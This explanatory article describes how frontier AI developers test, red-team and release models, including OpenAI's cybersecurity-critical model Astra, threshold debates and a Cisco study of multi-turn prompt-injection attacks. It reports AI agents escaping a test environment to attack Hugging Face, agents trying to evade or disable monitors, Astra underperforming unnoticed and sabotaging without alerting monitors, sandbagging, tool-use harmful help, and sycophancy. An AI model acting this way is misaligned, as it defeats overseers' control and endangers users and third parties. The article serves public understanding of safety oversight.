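# Internal evaluation and release guidelines at AI developers

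## What do these guidelines cover?

Companies that build large AI models have written rules for deciding when they may train a model further, give it to their own staff or release it to customers. The rules set out what employees must measure, who should look for ways to make the model fail, which protections must work first and who must approve the next step. OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have the best-known rules. The companies wrote the first rules voluntarily, and much of the testing still takes place in-house, as Business Standard reported in November 2026.

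### From training to release

A developer trains a model by feeding it large amounts of text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. In later rounds, known as reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights based on a score for each attempt. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which staff can test long before training ends. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, provides for such early tests when forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development.

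An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI uses tests by subject specialists on five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including laboratory troubleshooting. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the strongest settings and tools they have, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Other evaluations test whether the ordinary model refuses a harmful request, offers something safer, or goes along with it.

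In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Researchers mislead the model, ask it to play a role, or reword the same request until an attempt works. An evaluation usually sets every model the same tasks so that staff can compare scores, whereas a red-teamer changes tactics in response to the model's last answer. The two overlap in practice. OpenAI counts red-teaming by human experts among the "deep dives" it uses to check the results of its automated evaluations.

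A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. They also watch accounts for misuse, limit certain abilities to vetted customers, and protect the model's weights from theft. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users, who want the model's help in doing harm, and misaligned models, which do harm without being asked. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk, and a company that goes ahead accepts it.

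Employees often get a new model before customers do. Internal deployment means the developer's own staff or systems use the model for practical work. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's current rules, describes how the model then leaves an isolated research environment and gains access to the internet, staff conversations on Slack, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure.

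Release makes the model available outside the company, to selected customers or to everyone. If OpenAI later publishes a model's weights, lets customers train it further or adds a significant feature, the change can count as a new deployment that needs new tests. With a major release, the developer normally publishes a system card, which reports the tests, the safeguards and the known problems. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and gives its reasons for going ahead (Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

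OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's development and deployment into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards between stages.

### Which rules govern which decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It governs whether the company may continue developing a dangerous model and under what conditions it may release one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its framework tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each kind, it sets capability thresholds, which are levels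 of dangerous ability at which staff must have stronger safeguards in place.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that the company, applying these rules, placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. The framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release.

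Most chatbot failures fall far below that bar. A model that handles a suicidal user badly or coaches a swindler may do grave harm to one person, but nothing close to thousands of deaths. Developers deal with such cases in a launch review, their general check of a model or product before release, and in content standards, which define acceptable answers. OpenAI has handled these cases separately from catastrophic risks since it set up a team for the latter in 2023. At that time, a separate Safety Systems team looked after existing products such as ChatGPT, according to MediaNama. Google also reports content safety and advanced capabilities as separate assessments in its Gemini documents.

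Developers seldom publish their full rulebooks for launch reviews, but Anthropic has described one grading rule in detail. In a paper of 13 November 2026, it recommended that testers simulate a whole conversation and fail the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Business Standard retells the paper's example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they reveal a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people. Anthropic also warns against rewarding refusal for its own sake. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well on a refusal test but leave a person in distress without guidance towards help.

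Red-team procedures govern what the attackers may try and what a company must see before it trusts a safeguard. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet from inside its research environment or break through the environment's boundaries. In October 2026 it also described testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents. In some of these tests, advanced AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) tried to evade the monitors or switch them off. Both exercises test the company's own containment, so a failure bears on whether training may continue as well as whether a product may ship.

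Rules on internal use set when employees may work with an unreleased model and under what supervision. Before a model leaves its isolated environment, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easily a monitor can spot misconduct. Some of the tests replay records of real work done with Codex, the company's programming assistant. Employees who use Codex must then generally turn on Auto-Review, which judges potentially dangerous operations and sends them back to the user. Frontier safety frameworks also cover internal use, but only for the most serious risks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model at the High level for cybersecurity, the lower of the framework's two levels.

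### Rules for the model and rules for customers

"Guidelines" can also refer to documents that describe how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which staff use as a target in training. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company acknowledged at the same time that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An employee can read a rule and follow it, but a developer has to train a model to behave as described and then run evaluations to see how far the training worked.

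Usage policies bind customers to rules about what they may not do with a product, and the usual penalty for breaking them is losing access. OpenAI's platform safety teams write these policies, monitor use of the models, act against violations and pass on what they learn to upstream safety teams, according to the company's update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

Whether a risk can delay a model's release may depend on which document covers it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It defined the Critical level as the ability to create content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the new definition of severe harm. The company now handles it through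 the Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. A model's persuasiveness therefore no longer crosses a threshold in the framework that could delay its release, though the model can still break OpenAI's other rules.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes "harmful manipulation" among its risks. The company wrote the framework in 2026 to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework also covers loss of control, which OpenAI defines broadly enough to include a model that evades its developer's controls.

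### Text, procedure and practice

Developers apply a published framework through internal test questions, forms, working instructions and reports, which outsiders see only in part. OpenAI's staff compile a Capabilities Report on each model within the framework's scope and, where the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who review the evidence and recommend what to do. Employees may ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For a major release, OpenAI publishes an account of the tests and its reasons for releasing the model, which it may redact or shorten. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who hold its regular clearance and gives outsiders an edited version.

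Published guidelines can also lag behind a developer's actual procedures. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI offered some initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

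Actual practice is the hardest to see from outside, and often the public knows only what the company chooses to tell. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, describes new kinds of failure that staff found during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The evaluations before deployment had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and used them to design new evaluations. Reading the Preparedness Framework could not have revealed this gap in the tests or how quickly the company would react. Williams and Freund make a related complaint that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

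In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving four third-party assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, more access than most outsiders get. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible, depending on the assessment. What they see does not automatically become public. Terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

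### From GPT-2 to a dozen frameworks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in steps over the following months while watching for misuse, and published the full model that November. OpenAI made this "staged release" decision for GPT-2 alone and had no standing policy on which test results would lead it to withhold a model.

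Frontier safety policies arrived in 2023. In July, leading companies made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, developed the idea of such a policy. The UK Government described the idea that year in guidance for developers, who would assess the risks, set thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each one, and be prepared to pause if the measures were not in place.

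Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It matched levels of capability with required protections, which it called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The policy also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries it out. (Version 3.0, of February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause.)

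OpenAI (2023) announced in an October update for the UK's AI Safety Summit that it was preparing its own framework, and it published the beta version on 18 December. Staff were to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in each of the four risk categories, both with and without safeguards. With safeguards in place, a model would have to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further.

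At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

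The twelve policies differ in what they cover. All provide for deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. Cohere's policy deals largely with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, which OpenAI would mostly handle under its other safety rules.

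## How does a model get from evaluation to release?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first measure what a new model can do. Staff then compare the results with a written description of dangerous ability, choose protections to match, and judge whether those protections are good enough. The companies differ over which of these steps requires them to act. OpenAI first applied the strictest part of its procedure in the summer of 2026, to its model Astra.

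### OpenAI's thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, governed the Astra decision. It applies to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, if no earlier Safeguards Report addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only staff will use it. OpenAI reviews incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs) only if their abilities rise unexpectedly.

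OpenAI tracks a capability if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and staff must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe as the framework defines it, it must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of 2021, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of capability currently qualify, and each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

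| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a "novice" with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to equipment, makes a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. |
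| Cybersecurity | The model removes existing limits on the scale of cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation. | The model, given tools, finds unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working attacks on them unaided, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. |
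| AI self-improvement | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. | The model fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. |

If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls that protect the model from theft. A High rating in self-improvement requires only the security controls. If a model is rated Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had no such model and had not specified these measures, but it expected to update the framework before any model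 reached that level.

OpenAI also studies five capabilities that have no thresholds of their own, including self-replication and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Two of the five affect how staff handle every other category. The first is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If a model might do this, staff must find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The second is working for long periods without direction. A capable model might carry out an attack this way, so any model at High or Critical needs a report on safeguards against its own misconduct as well as against malicious users.

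### From test scores to a recommendation

Every covered model first goes through a set of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff compile the scores into the Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can order deeper research, such as laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.

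The group reaches its finding by weighing the scores with all the other available evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later discover better tools or ways of prompting it.

Staff begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. They list the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned deployment. They then choose safeguards for each one, decide how to measure whether the safeguards work, and set the result that would count as good enough.

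To address the risk from malicious users, OpenAI can argue that they cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. Evidence for the monitoring argument might include how often the monitors detect red-teamers and how quickly staff close off a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals). To address the risk from a misaligned model, OpenAI can argue that the model cannot carry out the harm alone, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions it would need.

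The Safeguards Report matches each route to harm with its protections, gives evidence that they work, notes missing information and assesses the residual risk. It replaced the 2023 method, which repeated the capability tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls that method flawed. A model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but its low score shows little about how hard the refusals are to get past.

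The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI attaches no probability or expected number of casualties to that phrase. The group considers the model's capability, the ways the harm could happen, the strength of the safeguards and how much risk other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its requirements, provided it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

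The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It aims to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision.

### The announced rewrite

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. The company wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described the plan more bluntly as a rewrite of rules that no longer fit the systems OpenAI was building.

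OpenAI's 18 November account of its practices describes a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which OpenAI accepts will slow its releases. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises the account in Chinese. It is unclear whether a new edition of OpenAI's framework has replaced the April 2025 one.

OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements, but it has not replaced the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the two documents as overlapping and intends to keep using the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks, including where its practice goes further than the law requires. Some legal duties depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but the Preparedness Framework applies regardless.

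### Astra from warning to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this view the night before, based on internal tests over the preceding few days and expert assessments. It had rated its earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

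OpenAI acted on the suspicion without waiting to confirm it. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The company planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

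OpenAI had already stopped some training for another reason. In July, its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

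OpenAI therefore kept developing Astra-class models after it had begun to suspect a Critical capability. Under the April 2025 text, it could do so only if it had already specified what a Critical standard required. It had described new security and monitoring requirements in blog posts, but on 18 August it still described the updated framework as future work. The 2025 text does not set out where or in what form OpenAI must specify the standard, so the company could treat its new requirements as sufficient. A stricter reader could object that OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before it had such a model, and that a threshold is most useful when the revision comes first.

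On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and set out its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean a model has seen the answers in training, so staff built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating much less text. It also discovered two flaws the testers hadn't known about and used them in an attack.

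Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws so that when a user opened a web file, Astra's commands ran on the computer itself. In the operating system, it chained several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. OpenAI based its finding on both the tests and the experts' work.

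OpenAI required safeguards against both malicious users and Astra itself. To guard against malicious users, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. In cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other systems have to catch what the model fails to refuse. For accounts that OpenAI considers risky, Astra refuses a wider range of requests.

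OpenAI staff tested whether Astra would attack on its own initiative. They took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which agents had broken into Hugging Face, and they planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A week later, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers let the model use tools, and can stop a task automatically.

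OpenAI had also found a weakness in that monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade detection, it could underperform in evaluations unnoticed and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting internal monitors. OpenAI noted that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions without being asked, and went ahead with the release.

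OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Two days before the release, it had announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The designation had little practical effect by itself and did not start a new round of safeguard work, because OpenAI had already made most of the changes when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold.

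OpenAI released Astra to ordinary users without its most dangerous abilities. They could use it for defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and OpenAI planned to offer them next to defenders through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for vetted security work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that Amelia Glaese, the OpenAI vice-president who oversees safety, told reporters the added measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

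Such interruptions can affect people who have nothing to do with hacking, for instance when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task that a customer's own software sends to the model stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own security weaknesses.

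OpenAI later found another gap in the safeguards it had released Astra with. Attackers who obtain a model's private reasoning can use it to train a copy that has the same skills but none of the safeguards. In internal tests described in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers recovered such reasoning in 54% of attempts on average from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, compared with 0.2% from the later GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must review its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, so its judgement of residual risk at release is provisional.

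The system card changes after release too. By the end of September, OpenAI had corrected health-test results that a misconfiguration had distorted and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Another appendix covered "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for models that reached certain thresholds. Anthropic (2026), a running record of changes to the policy, describes the deployment safeguards planned at that time. Staff would vet customers who needed looser restrictions, and classifiers would check requests and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough monitoring would follow, along with a procedure for patching jailbreaks that attackers had already found.

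Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, gave a major role to the Risk Report. A Risk Report covers the risk from all the models Anthropic has deployed, whereas OpenAI's two reports deal with one planned deployment. A system card still accompanies each new model and gives Anthropic's findings on individual thresholds. Risk Reports appear only every few months, so Anthropic also has rules for "off-cycle" updates, which assess models that arrive in between. It refined these rules in May 2026.

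Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for significant help with known kinds of weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. They roughly parallel OpenAI's High and Critical levels in biology, but the consequences differ. OpenAI's policy calls for halting development at Critical if the company has not specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic has dropped its comparable promise, and since April 2026 its policy has explicitly stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it considers that appropriate.

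Anthropic can also require more analysis of a model that has not crossed a threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had found that the model did not reach the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic explained that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

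### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They mark the points at which a model, without further protections, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Its approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory.

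Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests at intervals to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. It sets an alert threshold for each, low enough that a model should trigger the alert before it can reach the critical level between rounds of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. If the model had reached the critical level, the company would have had to prepare a safety case, and a governance body would have had to accept it before general release.

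Each company therefore has a different formal trigger. At OpenAI, the trigger is a finding that a particular model has crossed a threshold, and at the Critical threshold the duty applies from development instead of from release. Google DeepMind adds an earlier point for action, the alert, and reserves its full review for the critical level. Anthropic also makes findings on thresholds, but its decision to proceed depends more on the overall argument about risk in its reports. The difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is smaller in practice than in their texts, since "cannot rule out" served as an early warning for Astra.

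The timing of tests matters in all three systems because a threshold has no effect until someone measures the model. METR lists a timetable for evaluations as a common element of such policies, with tests during training and before and after deployment.

### Why a threshold in words leaves room for judgement

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires that a model can break into "many" hardened critical systems, without specifying a number. The published evidence on Astra covered a browser, an operating system and the flaws in V8. One evaluator might consider that enough because attacks on such widely used software affect many organisations, while another might first want to see successful attacks on other systems, such as the software of banks or power grids. OpenAI chose the interpretation that led to stricter safeguards, but the same wording could have justified keeping Astra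 at High while staff tested more systems.

The other thresholds raise similar questions. For High in biology, evaluators must decide when help to a novice becomes "meaningful" and how much of it the novice could have found with the tools available in 2021. For High in self-improvement, they must compare the model to an imaginary assistant helping people who work under 2024 conditions.

After publishing version 3.0, Anthropic discovered that readers could interpret one of its thresholds in two ways. It had described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole advance, but some readers might have thought it meant doubling researchers' productivity. A model could double productivity without doubling the rate of progress, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long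 experiments take. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026.

A numerical threshold would remove some of this discretion, but it would depend on a particular test. Once Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, and OpenAI had to build a replacement in case the model had already seen the answers. If the company had written an ExploitBench score into its rules in 2025, it would have had to revise the rule or rely on an outdated test. A description of the harm stays useful for longer, but somebody has to decide whether the evidence fits it, and at all three companies the developer's own employees make that decision.

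Anthropic made such a decision when it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Because its evaluators could not have someone build a weapon with the model's help, they had to infer from safer tasks how much the model would contribute, to whom, and whether the result would count as novel. A model might speed up an expert's work on a known pathogen and also suggest changes to it. Competent biologists could disagree about how far those changes must go before they make a new weapon. Anthropic had also reworded CB-2 in May 2026 to make it "better track the threat model of concern", so a finding that a model falls short of CB-2 also depends on the version of the policy.

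## What can testing and red-teaming show before a release?

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work mainly from test results. One clear success in a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard can fail. It is much harder to show that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguard is reliable. A model that passes may be safe, but the testers may also have asked the wrong questions, made too few attempts, or used a setting in which the model behaves differently than it will with customers.

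### The main methods

An automated test set is a set of tasks or questions with a fixed way of grading the answers. Staff can rerun it on every new version of a model, which helps them notice when an update has broken something that used to work. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams without such tests tend to notice problems only after release and create new failures as they fix old ones. But a test set covers only the failures its writers thought of, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

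AI models now grade many of the answers too. Before a release, Anthropic uses its own models, along with human review, to grade its safety tests. In its paper of 13 November 2026, the company warned that such graders can overlook harmful information and favour long answers and models from the same developer. Business Standard gives the example of a grader that rates an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Anthropic wants developers to compare AI graders with human experts before relying on the scores.

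A high score can also have causes unrelated to safety. A model may have seen the questions in training or found a shortcut to the answer. Anthropic corrected a web-research score for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check found 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When staff removed the leaks and ran those problems again, the model still solved eight of them, so the overall score barely changed. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can also change with the order of the answer options, or when testers replace multiple-choice questions with open ones.

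Expert red-teamers can look for weaknesses that no test set covers. A biologist can tell a useful laboratory instruction from one that only sounds right, and a security specialist can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Their findings don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter the same failures, because red-teamers search for them deliberately. How much they find depends on their skill and on the time and access the developer gives them.

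In automated red-teaming, a model carries out the attacks. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri has one model invent a situation and hold a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 starting scenarios. Staff can run far more conversations this way than human red-teamers could hold. However, an attacking model may miss tactics that a person would try, and if another model grades the conversations, the grader's weaknesses affect the results.

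Trials with human participants measure what people achieve with a model's help. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice, and these trials come closest to measuring that. But they are slow and expensive, and for ethical reasons researchers have to replace the dangerous task with a safer one.

Developers can also run an A/B test, in which a small share of customers gets the new version while another group keeps the old one, and compare the two groups' ratings and behaviour. The requests are real, which no other method can fully reproduce, but users may be satisfied with a bad answer. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out tasks for users, compared people's ratings of conversations with an objective check of the outcome. The agent had failed its task in 57.5% of the conversations that a panel of three people rated as satisfactory. This was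 about the same as the failure rate across all the conversations, so a good rating was almost no evidence of success.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and every attempt fails. If each attempt independently has probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 3,000 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and lower when p is higher, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the safeguard's true failure rate.

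A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million uses. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is. When a test produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. To lower this bound to ten failures in 10 million uses, testers would need about 3 million attempts without a failure.

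Developers' tests are often much smaller. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for researchers studying AI's effects on users, suggests at least 1,000 different items for simple single-question tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. With no failures, the upper bounds on the failure rate would be about 0.3% and 3%. Whole conversations are more realistic, but each one takes more work to write and grade, so testers usually have fewer of them and can't rule out failure rates as low.

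The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and typical of what customers will do. Test prompts are often not independent. If testers produce 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 basic requests, they may learn little more than they would from the original 100.

Attackers violate both assumptions. When a model refuses a request, an attacker uses what they learned from the refusal to change the request and try again. Once someone finds a wording that works, thousands of people can copy it. A weakness that random prompts would expose once in a million attempts could then appear in a large share of real attacks. Ordinary use also differs from the tests, since people may talk to a model for weeks, write in a language the testers neglected, or use it for a purpose nobody at the company expected.

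Anthropic's November paper recommends simulated conversations over single prompts because attackers escalate gradually. In the recommended setup, a second model plays the user and responds to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently on every run.

The network equipment and security company Cisco compared the two kinds of test on 15 models in 2026. It used about 30,000 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in which the attacker adapted. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates for the attacks:

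| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 against single-prompt attacks but worse in conversations. Cisco ran fewer than 100 conversations per model on average, so the order of two models with similar attack success rates may be due to chance. Chance cannot explain a rise as large as GPT-5.4's, whose rate was nine times higher in conversations than on single prompts. The study tested the models without the extra filters that a company may build around its product. Settings also made a large difference. Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode lowered its rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help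 Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco found no public benchmark or model card that reports differences of this kind.

A test result for one way of using a model may also not hold for another. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated programs through a graphical interface in Anthropic's pilot tests, it gave kinds of harmful help that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports similar results for the previous version, Opus 4.5. The model had learned to refuse in conversation but did not fully apply this when using tools.

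### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's launch review.
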